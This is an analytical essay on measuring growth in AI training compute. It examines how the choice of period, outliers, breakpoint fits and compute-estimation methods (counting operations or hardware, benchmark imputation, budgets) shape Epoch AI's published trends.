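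Late discoveries are more likely for language and vision models from 2010 to 2018, which Epoch AI says it has covered less thoroughly than later ones. Its database had only 283 of them in June 2026, compared with more than 2,300 released after 2018. A model can also be in the database for years without being ranked, because only 1,429 of the 3,731 models have a value for training compute. When staff first estimate an old model's compute, the effect on the frontier is the same as if they had just discovered the model.

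A model added to the database late displaces one near the bottom of the top ten, so each addition should change the growth rate only slightly. Errors in the compute estimates are more serious because they affect which models are selected. If two models used the same amount of compute, but one estimate is too high and the other too low, the overestimated model is more likely to enter the top ten. The frontier therefore contains more overestimates than underestimates, even if the estimates across the whole database are right on average.

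A simple model gives an idea of the size. Suppose that the true log compute of models from the same period follows a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and that each estimate adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. An estimate that is d orders of magnitude above the average is then too high by an expected

d · σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Epoch AI defines its accuracy grades as 90% intervals, so a record accurate within a factor of 3 has a σ of about 0.29, and one accurate within a factor of 10 has a σ of 0.61. If τ is 1.5 and a model's estimate is 100 times the average (d = 2), the estimate is expected to be too high by a factor of about 1.18 for records accurate within a factor of 3, 1.9 for those accurate within a factor of 10, and 3.4 for those accurate only within a factor of 30.

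This bias would not change the slope if the estimates were equally accurate throughout. But if the accuracy of frontier estimates had declined steadily from the first grade to the second over six years, true growth of 5x a year would look like 5.4x. As better information arrived, the recent estimates would fall on average, and so would the published growth rate. Leaving out large models that developers keep secret has the opposite effect, because it makes the recent frontier look too low.

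## How the period, outliers and breakpoints change the slope

Two analysts who count the same models can publish different growth rates because they choose different start and end dates, treat outliers differently, or disagree about whether the fitted line can change slope at a breakpoint. The choice of dates explains most of the gap between OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and the 5.7 months published four years later.

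### From 3.4 months to 5.7

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the source of the 3.4-month estimate, plots fifteen systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. The post also lists six important results that used little compute, but leaves them out of the fit. One of them is the Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are based.

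Leaving out small systems probably did not exaggerate the growth. The post gives enough figures to work out the compute of twelve of the fifteen systems, and a line fitted to those twelve has a doubling time of 3.3 months. Adding the six small results leaves the doubling time at 3.3 months, using the upper bound where OpenAI gives only a bound. Five of the six date from 2013 and 2014, so they lower the early part of the line about as much as the Transformer lowers the end.

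The period matters far more. Sevilla and colleagues refitted their own data to the years OpenAI had covered, and then to the years since:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8–6.2 | 1e16 to 1e21 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3–7.1 | 5e19 to 1e23 |
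| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9–6.8 | 8e16 to 7e22 |

The paper's main table has 91 systems since 2012 and gives the same rate. Over OpenAI's period, the 2022 data has twice as many systems as OpenAI's sample but gives almost the same slope, 0.98 orders of magnitude a year compared with OpenAI's 1.06. Over its whole period, the 2022 data gives 0.63. The longer period therefore accounts for about four fifths of the gap between 1.06 and 0.63, and differences in the systems and compute estimates account for the rest.

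Without the large-scale models, those with exceptionally high compute for their time, Sevilla and colleagues' figures give a doubling time of 4.5 months for OpenAI's period. That closes only about half of the gap between 3.7 and 5.7 months, measured in orders of magnitude a year, although they wrote that excluding these models would also explain the difference by itself.

In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim (2021) had already found different doubling times for different periods, using an earlier version of the same dataset with 57 models going back to 1957. The doubling time was 3.6 months over OpenAI's period and 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021. The 6.2-month figure excludes one or two models designed to use very little compute, and including them lengthens it to about seven months. Heim warned that the selection process was ambiguous and the dataset incomplete.

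The 2022 paper replaced this judgement with a rule. It dropped any model whose log compute was more than two standard deviations below the mean for models published within 18 months of it. This removed five of the 123 models, often from new fields such as poker. Sevilla and colleagues did not apply a similar rule to unusually large models because they most wanted to study those.

### One slowing trend or two

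In the table above, compute grows faster in each half than over the whole period because the two shorter lines do not meet. The line for OpenAI's period ends at 1e21 FLOP and the next one starts at 5e19, twenty times lower, which makes a single line through all the data less steep. Training compute did not fall by a factor of twenty in one month. The early line probably ends too high because several very large Go programs came out in 2017, and the next line probably starts too low because the dataset has many more small models from later years.

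Sevilla and colleagues offered two readings of these results. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, with its doubling time rising from about four months to about five. Alternatively, large-scale models may have split off from the rest in late 2015, in which case OpenAI had fitted one line to two trends. Training compute for regular models would then have kept growing at about the same rate, doubling every 4.5 months before December 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards. The team preferred the two-trend explanation, partly because new models after 2017 no longer fit the single fast trend.

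Neither reading explains the drop. If a single trend had slowed, the rate for the whole period should lie between the rates for its halves. The rate for the regular models also falls outside that range, since their doubling time over the whole period is 5.7 months, longer than in either half. The intervals for both halves include 5.7 months, so the data may not show any change.

Lyzhov (2021) presented evidence that OpenAI's trend had failed in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. The paper looked only at the largest training runs and found less than one doubling of compute between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018. By then, a model on OpenAI's trend line would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues summarized the result as a doubling time of more than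 two years from 2018 to 2020.

Lyzhov was right that the 3.4-month trend had ended, but comparing record holders exaggerates how abruptly it ended, because the comparison starts from AlphaGo Zero, which had used far more compute than any system from before 2017. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to record-setting models from 2016 to 2022 and found a doubling time of 8.5 months, with the line explaining 66% of the variation. Without AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, the doubling time was 7.5 months and the line explained 93%. By early 2022, five language models had passed AlphaGo Zero, and the largest of them had used four times as much compute.

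### Fitting a line that may bend

A more systematic way to look for a slowdown is to fit a line that may change slope at some date τ, called a breakpoint:

log₁₀ C = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the breakpoint τ and b + c after it. Analysts sometimes add a term that lets the line jump up or down at τ. They try every possible month for τ and keep the one that fits best.

A line with a kink always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the analyst needs a penalty for the extra flexibility. The usual choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

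BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of fitted parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared vertical distances from the line. The preferred fit is the one with the lowest BIC. With 60 models, each extra parameter adds 4.1 points to the BIC. A kink adds two parameters, the change of slope and the date, so it has to reduce RSS by about 13% to offset the increase. A kink with a jump has to reduce RSS by 18.5%.

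Lohn treats a BIC difference below 2 as insignificant and one between 5 and 10 as strong evidence. Lohn found a difference of 32 in favor of a kink for models with at least a tenth of the previous record's compute, and concluded that growth had slowed. Epoch AI found a similar slowdown in the running top ten in its 2024 analysis, with the best breakpoint in January 2018. For all notable models together, a straight line had the lowest BIC, although a kink toward faster growth did better in 42% of bootstrap samples.

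These results support parts of both 2022 readings. Growth slowed among the largest models, as a single slowing trend would predict, while notable models in general show no clear break. But frontier growth after 2018, at 4.2x a year, was much faster than the 2022 paper's separate large-scale trend.

Epoch AI suggested, without much confidence, that before 2018 researchers were using far less compute than they had available. That would have let them scale up quickly until runs reached about 1e22 FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. OpenAI's description of the earlier years fits this explanation. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, the chips used to train models, and large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to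 pay for them.

In a breakpoint search, a few unusual models can also look like a new trend, especially near the end of the data. Epoch AI therefore required at least ten models on each side of the breakpoint. But when it resampled the notable models and repeated the search, the 90% interval for growth after the breakpoint still ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. In some samples the breakpoint fell as late as October 2023, leaving only a few months of data for estimating the slope.

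### The AlphaGo outliers

In the 2022 dataset, AlphaGo Master (January 2017) used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) used about twice as much as AlphaGo Master. Of the two, only AlphaGo Zero was among OpenAI's fifteen systems, where its high compute near the end of the series made the line steeper. In the fit to twelve of those systems, AlphaGo Zero's compute is about ten times its value on the line, and leaving it out lengthens the doubling time from 3.3 to 3.6 months.

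As the series gained newer models, the two Go programs moved toward its middle, where a point has little effect on the slope of a single line. They still have a large effect on a line with a breakpoint around 2018, because they raise the end of the earlier segment and the start of the later one. The table gives growth rates for the running top ten from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, with the rate after the break shown for fits that have a breakpoint.

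| Fit | With both Go programs | BIC | Without them | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line since 2010 | 5.26x | 239.3 | 5.30x | 222.4 |
| Kink | 3.33x | 201.4 | 4.17x | 201.5 |
| Kink and jump | 4.35x | 195.1 | 4.82x | 203.2 |

BIC values are comparable only within a column, because the two columns use different data.

Epoch AI's headline comparison, 4.2x without the Go programs and 3.3x with them, comes from fits with kinked lines. The article calls 3.3x the best fit when the Go programs are included, but the fit with a jump has a lower BIC in the article's table and is the preferred fit in a footnote. The fits with the lowest BIC give 4.35x with the Go programs and 4.17x without them, so excluding them barely changes the estimate. Without them, the BIC difference between growth of 4.2x and 4.8x is under 2 points, too small to decide between the two.

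The jump is probably downward. A steeper line through the same recent models has to start lower, so the fit implies that frontier compute fell in mid-2018. In a later study, Epoch AI ruled out downward jumps because it considered them implausible for the frontier. Applying that rule here would probably restore both the kinked fit and the gap between 3.3x and 4.2x.

Epoch AI argues for excluding these two programs because they are not typical of modern machine learning. They learned to play a game by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), and most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. If they are included, a trend line with a breakpoint has to pass close to a peak that no other developer matched at the time, so growth looks faster before 2018 and slower afterwards than it was for everyone else. A forecaster who wants to know how fast ordinary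 training runs are growing has good reason to exclude the two programs.

However, a top-ten rule is meant to track the largest training runs, and the two excluded Go programs were the largest of their day. Epoch AI seems to have excluded them for their size rather than their type, because it kept AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which were also game-playing systems that learned by reinforcement. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, so the method is a weaker reason for exclusion than it was in 2024. The compute estimates are also uncertain, and AlphaGo Zero was not an outlier if its lower recorded value, 6.5e20 FLOP, is correct.

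Excluding the two programs is reasonable for extrapolation if the analyst also publishes the rate with them included. It is harder to justify in a history of the largest training runs.

### Chinese and non-Chinese models

In 2025, Epoch AI published growth rates for models developed in China and elsewhere, using a copy of its database from 7 January that year. Readers can see from its published method how much the result depends on decisions not given in the headline.

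Epoch AI divided 2,233 models into Chinese and non-Chinese groups by developer location, and removed AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero and separately fine-tuned versions of other models. It selected the running top ten in each group, then kept only the language and multimodal models released since 2018. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. It fitted straight lines, kinked lines and lines with upward jumps, with at least ten models in each segment.

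Epoch AI chose the fit with the lowest BIC unless another was within 2 points. In that case, it compared the fits by cross-validation, which means fitting the line to nine tenths of the data, measuring its error on the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth. If the errors differed by less than 5%, it chose the simplest fit. The table shows the growth rates under this rule and some alternatives Epoch AI tried.

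| Choice | Developed in China | Developed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | 2.9x since October 2021 | 4.8x, no break |
| At least five models per segment | Not stated | 4.4x since late 2019 |
| Lowest BIC always wins | 3.5x since April 2021 | 4.3x since December 2019 |
| Running top one, since late 2021 | 3.1x | 4.2x |

Epoch AI called the minimum of ten models "somewhat arbitrary". Reducing it to five lowers the non-Chinese rate from 4.8x to 4.4x a year, because the preferred fit then has a breakpoint in late 2019. With a minimum of ten, a fit with a breakpoint in December 2019 already had the lowest BIC, and the straight line was preferred only because of the rules for near ties.

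Each of these changes is modest, but the comparison between the two groups is more sensitive than either rate. Under the published method, the annual growth factor for compute outside China is 1.66 times the factor in China, so the gap would widen by a factor of 4.5 in three years. If the model with the lowest BIC is always chosen, the ratio is 1.23 and the gap would widen by a factor of only 1.9. The time Chinese developers would need to reach the non-Chinese trend's early 2025 level falls from about two years to a year and a half.

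The order of the filters matters because language models were still catching up with the frontier until about 2020. Epoch AI ranked all types of model first, which left out most language models from those years. Ranking language models only against each other would have kept them in and made the early part of the line steeper. In the 2024 analysis, which ranked them that way, the top ten grew 10.0x a year from June 2017. The difference from 4.8x is not entirely due to the order, because the studies also cover different years and the later one excludes Chinese models.

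### What the intervals leave out

For the 2025 study, Epoch AI resampled the models 1,000 times and searched for a breakpoint each time, so its intervals include uncertainty about the date of the break, which many published intervals leave out. But every round started from the same 49 or 60 models and required at least ten models per segment. Epoch AI had also already excluded the Go programs, chosen 2018 as the starting year and fixed the order of the filters. The intervals measure how much the slope could vary by chance given those choices.

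The choice of period, outliers and breakpoints can change the estimated slope by more than the width of its 90% interval. In the 2024 analysis, the interval for frontier growth since 2018 was 3.6x to 4.9x a year without the Go programs and 2.8x to 4.1x with them. Neither interval includes the other's central estimate, although the data differ by only two models. The four fits with breakpoints give rates from 3.3x to 4.8x a year, which over five years compound to between 400-fold and 2,600-fold growth. Publishing all four fits would give forecasters a better idea of the uncertainty than any one interval does.

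The same problem affects the series for AI chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, fitted a line to the computing power sold each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3x a year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. By November 2026 Epoch AI was reporting growth of roughly 6x in 2023 and 2.5x a year since 2024. The 2.5x rate is outside the earlier interval, but both estimates can be right, because one year of 6x growth followed by two years of 2.5x averages 3.3x a year. The headline rate may therefore have changed only because the starting date is later.

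Epoch AI sees some evidence of another breakpoint in that series, with growth slowing further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

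## Estimating compute when developers disclose nothing

The growth rates discussed so far treat each model's training compute as known, but for the largest recent models it is usually an outsider's estimate. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 1e25 FLOP to train. It took one figure, for Inflection-2, directly from the developer, estimated 24 others from parameter counts, chips, test scores, budgets or comparisons with other models, and gave no figure for the remaining eight. Two of these methods can give estimates for the same model that differ by a factor of three or four, so an estimate can change a lot when better evidence lets the analyst switch methods.

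### Counting operations or chips

If a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data, an analyst can count the operations:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes in training, counting repeats. Passing a token forward through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes another 4, for a total of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and processed about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 = 3.8e25 FLOP. Some models send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts. For these, N includes only the parameters that a token uses.

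The formula is an approximation. Epoch AI works through the original 2017 Transformer layer by layer and gets 7.0e18 FLOP, while the formula gives 9.6e18 for the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens. The formula's figure is higher mainly because it counts 62 million parameters that only store a list of numbers for each word, which the model looks up without doing any arithmetic. Without them, the formula gives 6.8e18.

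The other direct method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took about 2,500 V100-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip) to train. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 peaks at 1.25e14 FLOP per second, and a utilization of 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25e14 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP.

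Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization. The hardware method also depends on the number format, since chips run faster at lower precision. MedBERT, a medical language model, took a week to train on one V100, but its developers did not report the precision, and that alone makes the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of four.

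Both methods work best for developers that publish details. Epoch AI rated nine estimates on its 2025 list as high-precision, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The estimates are therefore least precise for the companies whose models usually lead the field.

### Benchmark imputation

When a developer publishes neither the model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI may estimate training compute from test scores. It collects scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for models whose compute is known. For each benchmark it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. In its simplest form the curve is

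s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where s is the score as a fraction of full marks, x is log₁₀ of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model scores one half, and k sets the steepness. The analyst then inverts the curve to get the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score:

x = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

Each benchmark gives one estimate, and Epoch AI takes the median.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. In one round, it left out the whole Llama 3 family.

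| Model left out | True compute | Estimated compute | Estimated / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 |

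The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Those seven comparisons alone give the same average, so they may be the entire test. Five of the seven estimates are too high, and the geometric mean of the ratios of estimated to actual compute is 1.4. DeepSeek-V2 has the largest error because it scored well for the compute it used, and the method gives higher compute estimates to models with better scores.

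No model in the test had used more than 3.8e25 FLOP, so the test gives little idea of the error for models that used more. The error is probably larger near the top of the curve, where each extra point of score implies a larger increase in compute. If k is 2, ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 88%. A rise from 50% to 51% then implies 5% more compute, while a rise from 95% to 96% implies about 30% more. A few badly written questions can therefore change the estimate for a model that scores close to 100% on a benchmark.

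Algorithmic progress causes a more systematic error. Better training methods and data let newer models reach the same score with less compute, but a curve fitted to older models still gives the compute those models would have needed. If a new model is three times as efficient as they are, the estimate is three times too high. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, though it thought the models whose compute it was estimating were probably even more efficient. It did not impute a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, because it expected the result to be too high.

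The error can also distort the growth rate. Suppose efficiency improves 3x a year and compute grows 5x. An analyst who imputed every model's compute from the same outdated curves would find growth of 15x a year, because they would be counting efficiency gains as extra compute. Imputed values are also no use for measuring how performance depends on compute, because they are calculated by assuming that relationship. Epoch AI advises users to exclude them from such studies, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

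Epoch AI does not use imputation for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models use more compute to work through a problem at length before answering, and they score higher than their training compute alone would suggest. Recent disclosures show how large the effect is. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1.

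Imputation would therefore probably rank o1 above GPT-4.5 in training compute. Yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's early reasoning models took only 1% to 30% as much compute as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the models OpenAI presumably built them on. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. All three have a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rise from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

### Bounds from budgets and company resources

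Sometimes the only clue is a remark about the cost of a training run. An analyst can divide that cost by the hourly price of one chip to get chip-hours, and then continue as in the hardware method. For example, $40 million at $2 an hour buys 20 million hours on Nvidia's H100, which peaks at about 9.9e14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilization, that comes to 2.5e25 FLOP.

Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP, a ninefold range, and recorded a single value of 3.4e25. For Mistral Large, which had a more definite cost figure, Epoch used a cloud provider's prices to estimate 1.1e25 FLOP.

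A company's total resources set a much looser limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. If all of it had gone into one run, at the same price and utilization, that run would have taken about 3e27 FLOP, at least six times what GPT-4.5 probably took. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the compute that five leading developers use, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Such estimates can rule out impossible values, but to estimate the compute for a single run, an analyst also needs to know how the company divides its chips between training, experiments and serving customers.

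Epoch AI also uses a developer's resources to judge whether a model's training compute passed a threshold. It put GPT-4.1 above 1e25 FLOP because the model outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. Better training methods could explain the performance, so this argument is weak even for a yes-or-no judgement. Epoch AI did not use it to estimate a specific amount of compute.

### Confidence grades

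Epoch AI assigns its three accuracy grades, each a 90% interval, according to how much of an estimate rests on assumptions.

| Grade | True value within a factor of | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | Reported figures, or one mild assumption such as utilization |
| Likely | 10 | Several ambiguous details, such as MedBERT's unknown precision |
| Speculative | 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

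Each factor is half an order of magnitude larger than the one before, and Epoch AI rounds the last one to 30 in some places. Each model gets a single grade for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three. A model with well-documented compute can therefore get a poor grade because its parameter count is unknown.

The grades are also too coarse for well-studied models. Epoch AI's example of a speculative record is GPT-4, with an estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP based on secondhand reports of its hardware and training time. Taken literally, the grade gives a 90% interval of 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP, which runs from about twice the compute of GPT-3 to more than any run known in 2025. Few people who have studied GPT-4 would accept either end. On its list of the largest models, Epoch AI calls the same estimate "low-precision", which is one step better than speculative.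 The grades are a useful warning, but simulations of errors in the database should use narrower ranges for models on which Epoch AI has published a separate analysis.

### How single estimates have changed

Google has not disclosed the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model of 2023. Epoch AI's estimate was 9e25 FLOP in February 2024, according to the background text of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. By mid-2025, the estimate was 5.0e25 FLOP. A copy of Epoch's database saved in early 2024 would confirm or correct the earlier figure, which is secondhand.

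Epoch AI combined benchmark imputation with a hardware-based estimate, and the hardware evidence is consistent with both 5e25 and 9e25 FLOP. Outside reports put the number of Google's fourth-generation TPU chips at 57,000 or 77,000. Each chip has a peak speed of 2.75e14 FLOP per second, so 57,000 of them at 40% utilization would have delivered about 1.7e25 FLOP a month. That gives 5e25 FLOP after three months of training and 9e25 after five and a half. Changing the assumed length of the run is therefore enough to explain the whole revision. The revision would hardly affect a growth rate fitted to dozens of models, but it would nearly halve the answer to a forecast question about this one model.

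For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, two of Epoch AI's own analyses disagree. The list of large models gives 6.4e25 FLOP, imputed from benchmarks. For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used the size of the cluster and the length of the run, because it had better evidence about these than about total FLOP. It drew partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. Its 10th and 90th percentiles were 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, and 90 and 165 days. At 35% utilization:

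- Low: 40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 9.9e14 × 0.35 = 1.1e26 FLOP
- High: 100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × 9.9e14 × 0.35 = 4.9e26 FLOP

This range is wider than it needs to be, because the two inputs are unlikely to both be at their low ends or both at their high ends. If the inputs are independent and roughly lognormal, the median is 2.3e26 and the 80% range is 1.3e26 to 4.0e26. The imputed value is a quarter to a third of the median. For the hardware estimate to be as low as 6.4e25, utilization would have to be 21% with the smallest cluster and shortest duration, or about 10% with mid-range values for both.

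The hardware estimate deserves more weight than the imputed one. OpenAI may not have used the whole cluster throughout, but the imputation method was applied beyond the range in which it had been tested, using benchmarks that strong models had already nearly exhausted. The imputed value was too low here, whereas algorithmic progress makes imputed values too high, so an analyst cannot correct them all by scaling them down.

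The compute estimate for GPT-4 matters more than most because other estimates depend on it. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said the model used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. That would be 8.4e24 FLOP, which Epoch AI raised to 1.0e25 because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2. Epoch AI also uses GPT-4 as a reference for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then reasons that Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up Sonnet 3.5, and that Opus 4, as a larger model, probably took between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP. The recorded value is 1.5e26, toward the top of that range. Revising the GPT-4 estimate could therefore shift the estimates for several later models, all in the same direction.

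Epoch AI has a high-precision estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP for training Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch based the estimate on training time, available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP.

### Shared errors and the slope

The effect of these errors on an estimated growth rate depends mainly on whether they go in the same direction. Suppose 60 models are spread evenly over six years and their compute grows exactly 5x a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude (OOM). The squared distances of their dates from the average date add up to 180. The last model is 2.95 years after the average date, so overestimating its compute sixfold (0.78 OOM) raises the slope by 2.95 × 0.78 / 180, or 0.013 OOM a year, and the fitted growth rises to 5.15x a year.

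The next table extends the example to more models. The last column shows the typical change, in either direction, when each erroneous estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of six.

| Models with sixfold errors | Change if all are too high (OOM a year) | Fitted growth | Typical change if directions are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 0.013 | 5.15x | 0.013 |
| Last five | 0.059 | 5.7x | 0.027 |
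| Last ten | 0.108 | 6.4x | 0.034 |
| All sixty | 0 | 5x | 0.058 |

Random errors partly cancel, so going from five models to ten adds little to their effect. But errors add up if they are all in the same direction and affect only one end of the series.

The methods in use are likely to produce errors that are shared across models and affect recent ones. Estimates imputed from the same curves all rely on the same out-of-date efficiency. If the last five models in the example were each three times as efficient as the curves imply, the fitted growth would be 5.4x a year. Estimates tied to GPT-4 share any error in its compute value, and a single assumption about utilization can be wrong for a whole generation of clusters.

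Sevilla and colleagues' bootstrap does not account for errors shared across models, because its random factors between one half and two are independent. If these factors are spread evenly on a log scale, they add a standard error of only 0.013 OOM a year in this example, no more than the change in slope from the sixfold error in the last model. A shared factor of two in the last ten models would change the slope by 0.042 OOM a year, enough to turn 5x a year into 5.5x. A bootstrap could include shared errors by drawing one factor per method or per generation of models in each round and applying it to the whole group.

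### Missing values since mid-2025

Models without a compute estimate are left out of the trend fit, and most of these models are recent. Half of the notable models lack an estimate, including almost all the leading models of the past year (Ritchie, 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*). No developer has directly reported the compute of any model on Ritchie's timeline of leading models. Most of the available values are indirect estimates that could be off by a factor of 30 or more (Bachler, 2026, *AI leaders say they want transparency*).

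In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. If the record had grown 5x a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.3e27 FLOP by then. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the record grew about 3.9x a year. If no model trained with more compute than Grok 4 had come out by September 2026, the rate since GPT-4 would be only 2.5x a year.

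Nevertheless, Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models remained at 5x a year in both September and November 2026. This could mean steady growth, or it could mean that the data effectively end in 2025. The estimate would barely distinguish the two even with complete data, because one year has little influence on a fit that begins in 2020. In the example with 60 models, suppose that growth fell to 2.5x in the last year:

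- If all the values are available, the fitted rate falls only to 4.75x.
- If compute did not grow at all in the last year, the fitted rate is 4.4x.
- If the last year's values are missing, the fitted rate stays at 5x.

All three results lie within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4x to 6x. An unchanged rate is therefore very weak evidence of steady growth.

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, gives the company's record of pretraining loss since 2023. OpenAI had released a similar record in November. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind its models. As 机器之心 reported, McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had each taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train,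 and many far less. Each of these models therefore used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute, though they came out up to a year and a half later.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms, which make total training compute a much poorer guide to capability than loss. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 1e26 FLOP. Estimating compute from capability would therefore produce the error that Epoch AI expected from imputing compute for newer models, and Kaplan's account is evidence of it from a developer. Loss curves do not solve the problem, because an analyst would need another curve, fitted to older models, to convert loss into compute, and better training methods would make that curve out of date too.

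Outside estimators have begun to revise their numbers. In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov reconsidered an earlier guess of 3e26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series. That guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 6 × 6.5e11 × (120 × 6.5e11) = 3.0e26. Nesov now suggests about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, for which the same formula gives 7e25. One disclosed upper limit led to this reduction of about three quarters, and Nesov also had to change the assumed number format and utilization to keep the model's running costs plausible.

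Anthropic's statement covers most, but not all, of its 2026 models, and Nesov points out that the larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 1e26 FLOP. The statement also gives a limit rather than a value for any particular model, so Epoch AI cannot fill in the missing values from it alone.

Filling in the missing estimates might not change the growth rate for frontier models, because only models that reach the top five by training compute count. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, with Grok 4 added, the fifth-largest language model used about 5e25 FLOP. A Claude model just under 1e26 FLOP could still qualify, but Claude models that used far less would not. If developers turn from larger runs to more efficient ones, their new models drop out of the series instead of lowering the fitted growth rate. The rate then describes the few developers who are still increasing the size of their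 runs.

In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that the training compute of the best models had grown more slowly than one might have expected a year before, and that GPT-5 had used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had projected from past trends that about 30 models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The projection covered only models whose compute Epoch AI could estimate, so a low count could reflect secrecy as well as smaller training runs.

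Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have had enough money and chips to keep their largest training runs growing at roughly the old rate. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. If a dollar also buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year, their total compute is growing 5.6x and 4.2x a year. Giving the largest runs a constant share of that compute would have roughly maintained the old rate, but the share may well have fallen, since the same spending pays for experiments and for serving customers.

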